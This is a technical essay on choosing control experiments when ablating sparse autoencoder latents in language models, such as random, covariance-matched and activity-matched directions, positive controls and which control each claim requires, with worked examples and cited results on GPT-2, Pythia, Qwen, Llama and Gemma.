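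An edit can raise or lower the log-probability of the answer. For small edits, the change is roughly $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that log-probability and $v$ is the injected vector. This change averages to zero over isotropic directions, so a researcher who averaged the signed effects of many injections could wrongly conclude that injections do nothing. The comparison should use the typical size of the effects, which is $\|g\|\,\|v\|/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, a live direction whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.1 would have 4.8 times the typical control effect.

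### How uneven the sensitivity is

Sensitivity is much more uneven in real models than in the four-dimensional example. Wang and colleagues computed $F$ exactly on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of the dimension depending on the layer, or about 15 to 130 directions. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 dimensions at early and middle layers, or fewer than about 8 directions. But for these larger models the paper used an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, which limits the measured effective rank to at most 1.2% and leaves out any sensitivity spread thinly over the remaining dimensions.

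Suppose a model's output is equally sensitive to 8 perpendicular directions out of 4,096 and insensitive to all others. A random direction has, on average, 8/4,096 of its squared length in the sensitive subspace. A live latent that lies entirely inside the subspace would have 512 times the average control effect. A latent with a cosine of 0.1 to the subspace has 1% of its squared length there and would still have about 5 times the average effect. A latent can therefore exceed the average effect of isotropic directions by overlapping slightly with a few sensitive directions.

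In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) observed this unevenness by perturbing activations directly. They found the most sensitive directions for a given layer and prediction, then applied perturbations of equal norm inside and outside the subspace these directions span. At almost every layer, perturbations inside the subspace changed the output by orders of magnitude more than those outside it, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the model.

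The formula's predictions also matched the measured KL well for perturbations of moderate size, where the KL was large enough to measure reliably. For the usual training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct token, the gradient term predicted nearly all of the change and the quadratic term added little. Switching from KL to log-probability therefore tests a different kind of sensitivity, and a latent can beat the control on one measure but not the other.

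For the France latent, the formula is only approximate. A fall from 0.80 to 0.30 means the logit of "France" has dropped by 2.23 relative to the other tokens. If those tokens keep their relative probabilities, the exact KL is 0.53, while the formula gives 0.40. The later layers may add further nonlinearity, since the edit is 15% as long as the activation. The researcher therefore has to run the injections instead of calculating their effects from $F$.

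### Removing content and adding it

Ablation removes something from the activation, while injection adds something new. The formula for small edits gives the same KL for both signs of an edit, because $v^{\top} F v$ doesn't change when $v$ becomes $-v$, but the sign can matter for larger edits. Daniel (2024) cites Lindsey's (2024) observation that ablating a latent has a much greater effect than other perturbations, including doubling it. Doubling the France latent adds $15\,d$ and ablating it subtracts $15\,d$, so the two edits differ only in sign.

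Some of this asymmetry can come from the outcome measure. Suppose doubling the latent raises the logit of "France" by 2.23, as much as ablation lowers it. The probability then rises from 0.80 to 0.97, and the KL is 0.25, less than half the 0.53 for the ablation. The probability has more room to fall than to rise. An asymmetry in KL is therefore weak evidence that removing content is special, unless the changes in the logits are asymmetric too.

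Doubling the latent's contribution is still a useful extra condition, since it edits the same tokens along the same direction and by the same amount as ablation, but removes nothing. If the two edits change the answer's logit by similar amounts in opposite directions, the output depends on how strongly the latent fires, at least over that range. If ablation changes the logit far more than doubling does, the output seems to depend on whether the contribution is present at all. Injecting an unrelated direction can't distinguish between these cases because it leaves the contribution in place.

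Reversing the sign of the injection doesn't turn it into a removal, because the dead latent contributed nothing to $h$.

### Directions that resemble real activations

The injection can also take the activation further outside its normal range than ablation does. In the France example, an injection of length 15 makes the activation's component along a random direction about seven times its usual size. Ablating the France latent changes the component along $d$ from 15 to 0, which is an ordinary value because the latent is zero on most text. The ablated activation may still combine features unusually, because it comes from a prompt about Paris but has no France component.

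A value outside the normal range might badly disrupt the later layers, or it might barely affect them because training never made them sensitive to it. An isotropic injection can therefore overstate or understate the damage from an edit that stays within that range.

One remedy is to match the covariance of real activations, which describes how much each component varies and which components vary together. The researcher estimates the activations' mean and covariance from a large sample of text, then draws two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The difference between the two vectors, rescaled to the edit norm, tends to have larger components in dimensions where activations vary more. In the four-dimensional example, suppose activations have a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others. Covariance-matched directions then score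 4.8 on average instead of 3, and the France latent's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3 to 1.9.

Another remedy is to subtract the activation at one token from the activation at another, taken from an unrelated text, and rescale the difference. An SAE models an activation as a constant offset plus a sum of meaningful directions. If this is right, the offset cancels and the difference is a mixture of things the model represents.

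Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared these baselines on GPT-2 Small in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Lee described the design in an earlier post under the name Daniel. They perturbed the activation entering layer 6 at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. The perturbations had lengths of up to 101, while two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The table ranks the directions by their average KL at equal perturbation length.

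| Direction | Subtracts the original activation? | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | No | Smallest |
| One covariance-matched vector minus another | No | Much larger than isotropic |
| One real activation minus another | No | Slightly larger than covariance-matched |
| Covariance-matched vector minus the original activation | Yes | Larger than the covariance-matched version above |
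| Another real activation minus the original activation | Yes | Larger than the real-activation version above |

Heimersheim had earlier used the directions in the last two rows and found that moving towards another real activation changed the output more than moving towards a covariance-matched random vector, which suggested that real directions are special. In Daniel's comparison, the gap nearly disappeared when both directions were computed without subtracting the original activation.

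Daniel recommends leaving out the original activation, $h$, so that the comparison with directions that don't involve it is fair. An ablation does involve it, because adding $-15\,d$ removes part of $h$. In the France example, this edit has a cosine of 0.15 with $-h$. The difference between another activation and the original removes far too much of $h$ to match this. If the two activations have equal norms, the cosine of their difference with $-h$ is 0.71 when they are at right angles and 0.5 when their cosine with each other is 0.5.

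The researcher can build a control that subtracts the right share. Take a random or covariance-matched direction, remove its component along $h$, rescale the rest to a unit vector $m$, and add

$$v = 15\left(-0.15\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} + 0.99\,m\right)$$

Like the ablation, this edit has norm 15 and leaves the activation with norm 98.9. An injection perpendicular to $h$ can't match both norms. The control shrinks the whole activation slightly and adds something unrelated, so it still doesn't remove any particular content.

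The GPT-2 experiments also tested SAE decoder directions. Daniel picked latents that were silent in the test sequence, so injecting their directions is close to injecting a dead latent's direction. For every type of SAE in the study, these directions changed the output more on average than isotropic directions did, even though a silent latent contributes nothing to the model's answer. So if a live latent's direction also changes the output more than an isotropic one, that alone is not evidence that the model was using the latent's content.

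The results of the comparison with covariance-matched directions depended on the SAE. Directions from sparser SAEs, in which fewer latents fire per token, had larger effects. Daniel suggests that these directions may align more closely with the directions in which activations vary most. That would again be a property of the direction, not of the text on which the latent fires.

Isotropic baselines had already misled researchers about SAE reconstruction error. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which had looked like a pathology of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim used a covariance-matched baseline instead and no longer found the effect of the errors unusually high, although it varied between layers. A researcher who uses only isotropic controls for an ablation could likewise credit a latent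 with an effect that most directions with realistic variance would have.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) examines how the model's output changes as an edit gets longer. Real activations sit on plateaus, where edits hardly change the output until they reach a certain length. Artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when they copied some of the statistics of real ones. GPT-2 was also more sensitive to perturbations towards real activations than to perturbations in random directions.

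On a plateau, a control injection can look harmless only because its norm is slightly too small to have an effect. If the injections do nothing at norm 15 but match the ablation's damage at norm 18, the gap between injection and ablation is less impressive than it looks. Repeating the injections at a few larger norms would reveal this.

Experiments in 2026 made a similar comparison on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, which are newer and larger than GPT-2 Small. They turned the activation at the last token of a prompt towards a chosen direction at an early layer, without changing its norm, and measured how far the activation moved near the end of the model. Some of the directions were contrastive, meaning the difference between the average activations on two sets of 30 matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. These produced a response at much smaller angles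 than differences between activations on random text. In most cases, SAE directions behaved much like the random differences, whether their latents were the ones that fired most strongly on the prompt or were picked at random from the dictionary.

This is compatible with the GPT-2 results, because the random directions in the newer experiments came from real activations and were a stronger baseline than isotropic vectors. Those experiments also pushed activations towards each SAE direction and never removed a latent's contribution, so ablating the same latents might have a larger effect. But a researcher can't assume a meaningful latent will have a larger effect than a realistic baseline.

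A contrastive direction could serve as a positive control, an edit the researcher expects to have an effect. For the France latent, it might be the average activation on prompts about Italy minus the average on matched prompts about France, rescaled to norm 15. If this edit also leaves the probability of "France" unchanged, an edit of norm 15 may be too small to affect the answer at that layer, and the control injections' lack of effect would mean little.

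### What fifty random directions did to Qwen

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared SAE directions with isotropic ones in text that the models wrote themselves. On Qwen3-1.7B, they subtracted the directions of three SAE latents associated with introspective and philosophical text. Three of the six prompts were practical tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes and product names. A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers.

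The random injections distorted the activations by almost the same amount. A pilot with 5 directions produced no flagged answers out of 240, so the 95% upper bound on the rate was 1.6%. With 50 directions, the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 answers, and the bound fell to 0.54%. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read those six answers, they found two repetitive loops, three ordinary phrases in brackets such as "fiscal year (FY)", and one borderline case. So the size of the edit doesn't explain the invented codes.

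The same answers look different on other measures. The table gives the share of answers with invented codes, the share that were very short or stuck repeating a word or character, and how varied their vocabulary was relative to unedited answers.

| Outcome on Qwen3-1.7B | Three latents | 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented codes | 9.7% | 0.25% |
| Very short or stuck in a loop | 4.2% | 8.5% |
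| Variety of vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.65 |

If the researcher had measured loops instead, the random directions would have looked about twice as damaging as the latents. An injection therefore controls for generic damage only on the outcome the researcher measures. An injection that leaves "France" at 0.78 may still disrupt the rest of the model's answer.

On the two other models, the latent directions made more answers to practical prompts degenerate (very short or stuck in a loop) than random directions did, but only with one sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the sum of three latent directions made 20.8% of these answers degenerate, compared with none of 120 under random directions. Adding the sum made none degenerate, against 2.5% for random directions, but the vocabulary was much less varied than with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, adding three latent directions made 58.3% degenerate,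 against 1.7% for random ones, and subtracting them made 2.8% degenerate, against 5.0%.

These results support using random directions as a control, but they don't transfer directly to ablation. The edits had the same length at every token, whether or not the latents fired there, and on Qwen they were about as long as the activations. The 72 answers with the three latents came from only six prompts, so the 95% interval for the rate of invented codes, 4.8% to 18.7%, is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the answers were independent.

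### The objection that a placebo should do nothing

Random directions have effects of their own. On Qwen, injecting them reduces the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare the kinds of damage instead of treating the random condition as a null. Random directions can also alter a model's safety-relevant behaviour.

One could object that an active placebo is a poor control. Drug trials use sugar pills because the pills have no effect of their own on the disease. An injection that lowers the probability of "France" also breaks Bots and colleagues' rule that a negative control must not cause the outcome.

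An injected direction can disturb the model, and the researcher wants to measure that disturbance. It corresponds to the effect of the fluid in decaffeinated coffee. A control that couldn't disturb the model would have the same problem as zeroing a dead latent. Bots and colleagues' rule suits observational studies, but in an ablation, the edit itself causes the suspected side effect, so the control has to be able to cause it too.

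I find this reply convincing for damage that the ablation could also do, but not for activity that comes from somewhere else.

The injected direction may carry content related to the answer, or it may push the activation to a value that no ablation would produce. Either problem makes the control's effect too large, so the latent looks less specific than it is. A large gap between the effects of the ablation and the injections is still good evidence that the latent is specific, because these problems would have narrowed it, but a small gap is harder to interpret because it could come from either an unspecific latent or a flawed control.

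The control's activity also means that the researcher should report its effect alongside the ablation's rather than subtract it. If the ablation lowers the probability by 0.50 and the injections lower it by 0.15 on average, the content's effect is not 0.35. In the four-dimensional example, the control average of 3 is the sum of the four diagonal entries of $F$ divided by 4. The first axis, which is the France latent's, contributes 9/4, or 2.25, so three quarters of the average control effect comes from the controls' own overlap with that axis. Subtracting the average would remove part of the effect under test.

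### Another meaningful latent might do the same

Even a realistic random direction doesn't show the effect of disturbing other content that the model represents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this on Qwen with five other sets of three latents. These latents were active on practical prompts but not specific to introspective text, and the sum of each set's directions had nearly the same length as the original sum. None of the 360 answers contained invented codes, so subtracting just any three meaningful directions is not enough to produce them.

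However, the other sets did a lot of general damage. Depending on the set, between 8.3% and 54.2% of answers were degenerate, compared with 8.5% for random directions of slightly greater length. Three of the five sets were clearly above the random average, at 15.3%, 27.8% and 54.2%. A researcher who compared one of those three only with random directions might have concluded that its latents were especially important for coherent text, even though other latents would have done as much harm or more.

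Besides the France latent, the prompt "The city of Paris is located in the country of" probably activates latents for capital cities, for Paris and for sentences about location. Removing one of the others might lower the probability of "France" as much as removing the France latent does, and injecting a dead or random direction cannot rule that out.

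## Ablating live latents matched for activity

The researcher can zero another latent that fires on the same prompt and check whether this lowers the probability of "France" as much as zeroing the latent under test. In an activity-matched control, the other latents also fire about as often and as strongly as the tested one. Unlike an injection, each ablation removes a contribution that the model computed for this prompt.

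Suppose the researcher zeroes twelve matched latents, one at a time, and the probability never falls below 0.71, compared with 0.30 for the France latent. Then zeroing a latent this active doesn't usually lower the answer's probability that much. But if zeroing each of four of the twelve lowers the probability to 0.35 or less, the France latent is one of several that the answer depends on, even if fifty random directions left the probability near 0.78.

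### Choosing the latents

1. Run the unedited model on the test prompts and record every latent's activation at the positions that the ablation will edit.
2. Keep the latents that fire at nearly all the positions where the tested latent fires.
3. Discard near-copies of the tested latent, and put latents for related content in a separate group.
4. From the rest, choose latents whose edit norms are close to the tested latent's, at each token if possible.
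5. Zero each of them at the same positions with the same code, and log the edit norm of every run.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because two latents can fire equally often without firing together. If each fires independently on 1% of tokens, the control is inactive on 99% of the tokens where the tested latent fires. Frequency at the test positions is a better guide, because two latents that each fire at 90% of those positions must overlap on at least 80% of them.

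How often a latent fires across general text is still somewhat useful as a second criterion. A latent that fires on almost any text may carry something that later layers depend on everywhere, so zeroing it could do far more damage than zeroing a rarely active latent of the same strength.

Matching on frequency alone doesn't control the size of the edit, since one latent may typically fire at 3 and another at 15. Even matching size to within a factor of two is loose, because it allows edits of norm 7.5 to 30 as controls for an edit of norm 15. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the norm, so the largest of these controls could have 16 times the KL of the smallest because of norm alone. Matching on average activation can also be inadequate, since a control that averages 15 across all prompts may fire at only 5 on the prompts where the tested latent fires at 25.

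A strict match may leave few candidates or none. If 41 latents fire at the final token and the France latent is the strongest, no other single latent can match it. The researcher could zero several weaker latents together to reach norm 15, which removes several kinds of content at once, or use prompts on which the France latent fires less strongly. With twelve controls on one prompt, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/13, or about 0.08. This scarcity is a disadvantage of matched ablation compared with random vectors, which the researcher can generate in any number. Using different controls on different prompts reduces the problem.

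Whether to exclude related latents from the controls depends on the claim. A latent for Paris may help the model produce the same answer, so zeroing it could do real damage and make the France latent's effect look less distinctive. Excluding related latents makes sense if the claim is that the France latent matters more than unrelated content, but not if the claim is that the answer depends on this latent in particular, since related latents are then the most relevant comparison. Testing both groups and reporting them separately covers both claims. Latents can reasonably be excluded based on their decoder cosines or the text they fire on, but not based on the effect of ablating them, for the same reason as with injected directions.

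### Matching a whole set

Hoang and colleagues used activity-matched sets when testing whether latents contribute to particular tasks. In one task, Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, such as the label "find" for "produce" and "smell". Gemma-2-2B must then label a new list that mixes one of these sets with distractors. They collected every latent that fired at the final token on at least 90% of prompts and did so consistently across groups of prompts. Nine latents in a TopK SAE qualified.

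They zeroed all nine latents at the final token, this time adding the reconstruction error back. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 18.4%. They also zeroed 20 sets of nine other latents with similar firing frequency and average strength. Accuracy under these controls averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

The matched ablations clearly had an effect, since their average loss of 6.4 points is about seven standard errors from zero. None of the 20 sets could have come close to the damage from the selected nine. No value among 20 can lie more than 4.4 standard deviations from their mean, so every matched set left accuracy at about 76% or higher.

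The table gives the results for all four tasks and three types of SAE. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy after zeroing the selected latents, and the second is the average over the matched sets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word Content | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
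| Applying rules about invented words | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translating words | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

With dead latents as controls, the second figure would have been 100% in every cell. The difference matters most where the effect is small. Zeroing the selected ReLU latents lowered the score on the copying task by 4.3 points, but zeroing the matched sets lowered it by 1.7 points, about two fifths as much. Some of the drop from the matched sets may come from latents that also help with the task, which would make the control stricter.

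The match can't be perfect if Hoang and colleagues measured frequency at the final token of the same prompts. Their selection rule takes every latent above the threshold, so the controls must come from latents that fire less often or less consistently. The average edit would then be somewhat smaller in the control runs. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points, but it could affect the cells with small gaps.

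Matching latents one by one also doesn't equalize the norm of the combined edit, which depends on how much their decoder directions overlap. Latents that serve one function may well have similar directions, and zeroing them together would then produce an edit with a larger norm than zeroing a random set with the same activations.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, which matches the combined norm, tests whether the latents that fire when a model answers after written reasoning also support the answer it gives without reasoning. It finds the latents that fire both with and without reasoning, and subtracts their contributions from the run without reasoning. This substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while three control ablations had effects close to zero.

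The first of the three controls draws the same number of latents as the edit under test, from those that fire in only one of the two runs. Some of these fire only in the run with reasoning, so subtracting their contributions in the direct run removes nothing. The second control draws only from latents that fire in the direct run, so every latent is live, but its edit may have a much smaller norm than the one under test. The third draws from the same live latents and matches the norm of the combined edit. Its near-zero effect is the best evidence of the three that the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

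The study also zeroed the strongest latents in the direct run, using as many as there were shared ones. This did only slightly more damage than zeroing the shared latents, which may be because the two sets overlap heavily. If so, the unshared latents are mostly weak, and matching the norm may be impossible. For example, suppose zeroing the shared latents makes an edit of norm 50, and the other 20 live latents fire at 3 each in perpendicular directions. Zeroing all 20 makes an edit of norm 13.4, so no selection from them can reach 50. Because a norm-matched control can fall short in this way, the researcher should report the norm it achieves for each layer and prompt.

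### Matching under the conditions of the test

A latent's activity can change when the experiment changes the model's behaviour. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* pushes Llama-3.3-70B's activations towards an irrelevant topic at every token the model generates. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model broke off, started again and gave a better answer. The researchers found 26 latents whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. When they zeroed all 26 during generation, the rate of successful self-correction fell to 2.8%.

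For comparison, they zeroed three sets of 26 random latents matched for firing frequency and for strength when active, using the same prompts and random seeds. The rate rose slightly to 4.2%, within the confidence intervals. Generic damage from zeroing active latents therefore doesn't seem to explain the fall, although the fall is modest. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points if the trials are independent, but they share 38 prompts, so the interval should be somewhat wider.

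The researchers measured the latents' activity on text that the model generated without steering, but ran the ablations under steering. The selected latents fired 4.4 times as strongly during off-topic passages as in responses without self-correction. A selected latent and its matched control might therefore both fire at 2 on unsteered text, but under steering the selected latent might fire at 8.8 while the control still fires at 2. The control edit would then be too small when the model is most likely to correct itself. Measuring activity on steered responses, before any ablation, would avoid this.

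The ablation had to run under steering because, without steering, none of the models tested corrected itself in 7,892 trials, so no ablation could have lowered the self-correction rate. A control can therefore be vacuous even when its latents are live, if the outcome is already at its minimum.

A successful matched control also doesn't confirm what the latents represent. About half of the 26 latents fired more on off-topic text, as a detector of distraction would, and the rest fired more when the text was on topic. On 20 new prompts, zeroing either group reduced self-correction by a similar amount. The matched ablation supports the claim that this set contributes to self-correction, but not that its members detect going off topic.

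### Measured and guaranteed nulls

A control's null result is informative if the edit changed the model's activations and the outcome could have changed but didn't (a measured null). Zeroing a dead latent produces a guaranteed null. Zeroing a matched latent can also produce a guaranteed null if the latent is silent where the researcher measures the outcome.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* zeroes latents that respond to a single word and measures the change in that word's logit at the positions where the latent fires. Each of these latents has five controls from the same SAE whose average strength when active is within a factor of two of its own. The paper measures the controls at the single-word latent's positions and describes them as causally inert. But a latent that fires only in legal contracts can qualify as a control for a latent that responds to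 a word from a recipe, and it would be silent at that word's positions. The controls may therefore include both latents that fire at the measured positions and latents that don't. The paper does not report how often the controls fired there.

In five of the seven combinations of model and SAE, the controls' median change in the logit was not zero, so at least half of those controls must have fired somewhere that affected the measurement, unless numerical rounding produced the differences. The largest median was on Llama-3.1-8B, where zeroing a control lowered the logit by 0.0012, compared with 0.3744 for a single-word latent. In the other two combinations, the control median was 0.00000, so half or more of the controls may have been silent.

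Even the non-zero medians could understate the effect of ablating a live control. If a control fired at 2 of 100 measured positions, an average drop of 0.0012 would correspond to an average drop of 0.06 where it fired. Reporting the effect only at positions where the control fired, and the number of such positions, would separate measured nulls from those guaranteed because the control was inactive.

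The paper's other, stricter control zeroes latents whose decoder directions are as close as possible to the embedding of the tested word, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing these latents lowered the word's logit by 1.318 on average, compared with 1.908 for the single-word latents. The controls therefore account for much of the effect that a reader might otherwise attribute to the single-word latents alone. The single-word latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine comparisons. However, the match was poor on Llama-3.1-8B because few other latents point as closely towards a word's embedding as the single-word latents do.

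### A matched control that rarely fires at the tested token

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses activity-matched latents on a larger scale. It trains TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and finds the next token that each latent is most strongly associated with. It then subtracts the latent's contribution and tests whether the model gets worse at predicting that token than at predicting other tokens. For latent $f$ and token $C$, the test statistic is

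$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in loss where $C$ comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error. A latent passes if $S_f$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive.

The study selected 600 latents that were each strongly associated with a token, and could test 405 of them against matched controls. Each of the 405 had three controls from the same layer, which had similar firing rates and average activations but were associated with other tokens. The study tested each control on the selected latent's token. Of the selected latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

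Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A selected latent needs to pass only once, while its control result counts as a pass only if at least two of its three controls pass. Using only the first control gives a rate of 2%, so the fairer comparison is 45% against 2%. The 2% rate is close to the 2.5% of cases in which a normally distributed statistic exceeds 1.96 by chance, so the controls behaved much as they would if removing them had no particular effect on the token.

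That is what one would expect if they were usually silent there. In the Pythia-160M SAEs, 32 of 6,144 latents fire at each position, an average firing rate of 0.5%. The testable selected latents had a median enrichment of about 55, meaning that their token comes next 55 times as often when they fire as it does in general. Equivalently, they fire 55 times as often before their token as they do in general, so a latent with this enrichment and the average firing rate would fire before about 29% of its token's occurrences. A control with the same firing rate but no relation to that token would fire before only about 0.5% of them. Ablating the control would remove nothing at most of the positions that determine $\Delta L_C$, although edits at earlier tokens could still influence the result.

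An earlier run of the same experiment is consistent with this concern. It used one control per latent, matched only on firing rate, and 7% of the controls passed, compared with 46% of the selected latents. That run also projected out the whole decoder direction, which normally changes the activation even where a latent is silent. The study later changed the ablation, the matching, the definition of a latent's token and the standard error, so nobody can attribute the fall in the control rate to any one change.

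The comparison still shows that the test rarely passes latents unrelated to the token, and that a latent's strong association with a token is informative about its effect on predicting that token. Testing whether ablating another live latent would do the same damage would require controls that fire before the same token at similar strength.

### Positive controls

More than half of the selected latents failed the test. They may not have the specific effect, or the test may have missed it. A positive control, an edit that should have an effect, helps tell which.

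*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses the gradient of the token's logit as its positive control. A small step in the activation along this direction should change the token's logit more than an equal step in any other direction, so ablating the direction should damage the prediction of that token more than other predictions. The table shows how often the test detected this difference, how often the relative effect was reversed, and how many of the selected latents passed.

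| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Wrong relative effect | Selected latents that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The study accepts a positive control only if fewer than 10% of its effects go the wrong way, and the control missed this threshold in both Pythia-410M configurations. The test still seems able to detect some effects in this model, since 42% of the selected latents passed at layer 8, compared with only 7% of the positive controls. The problem seems to be the positive control itself. The activation may have had a negative component along the gradient, in which case removing that component would raise the token's logit. Without a valid positive control, though, it is hard to interpret why latents failed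 on Pythia-410M.

On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls, and 40% of the selected latents passed. If the latents' effects were as easy to detect as those of the gradient directions used as positive controls, the true share would be about 44%, so a lack of sensitivity would explain little of the shortfall. But the effects of real latents are probably smaller and easier to miss. The 90% figure may also be too high, because the study used the same statistic to choose configurations with a valid positive control and to measure detection in them.

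A researcher can avoid the sign problem by subtracting a vector of fixed length along the gradient instead of projecting the direction out. For the France latent, subtracting a vector of norm 15 along $g$, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, lowers that log-probability by about $15\,\|g\|$ if the response is roughly linear. Under this approximation, no other edit of that norm lowers it more. If even this edit leaves the answer unchanged, the experiment can't show that the France latent is irrelevant.

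Passing that check isn't enough, because a test that detects the largest possible effect can still miss a moderate one. A better positive control has about the smallest effect the researcher would care about. One option is a live latent that an independent experiment has shown to affect the answer moderately. Another is a shorter step against the gradient, sized so that the probability is expected to fall by, say, 0.05.

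A different intervention can also reveal effects that ablation misses. When the same study activated the selected latents where they are normally silent, 65% of the 405 helped the model predict their token, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. The study ran no matched controls for this intervention, so the 65% may include generic effects. Still, a claim that a latent is irrelevant should cover only the intervention and outcome tested.

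### Which control a claim needs

The controls in the table are cumulative for most purposes. For example, a researcher who claims that the France latent matters more than other active latents should also have shown that ablating it changes the output and that the size of the edit doesn't explain the change.

| Claim | Control | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The ablation code adds no change of its own | Zero a dead latent | The activation stays the same within a preset tolerance, and zeroing a live latent changes it by the expected amount |
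| Removing this latent changes the output | An unedited run on the same prompts | Both runs treat the reconstruction error in the same way |
| The size of the edit doesn't explain the change | Inject dead or random directions at matched norm | Same tokens, both signs, and enough independent directions |
| Sensitivity to realistic directions doesn't explain it | Inject covariance-matched directions or differences between real activations | Same norm, and a similar share of the original activation removed |
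| This latent matters more than other active latents | Zero live latents matched for activity | The controls fire at the same positions with similar edit norms |
| This set of latents matters more than other active sets | Zero live sets matched on the norm of their combined edit | The achieved norm at each token, and overlap in function |
| The answer depends on this latent rather than on related ones | Zero related live latents separately | The selection of related latents precedes any measurement of their effects |
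| The latent affects this answer and little else | Measure other answers and unrelated prompts on which the latent fires | The edit is non-zero there, and the outcome could have changed |
| The latent has no important effect on this answer | A positive control with the smallest effect that would matter | The test detects it reliably, and the latent was live when ablated |
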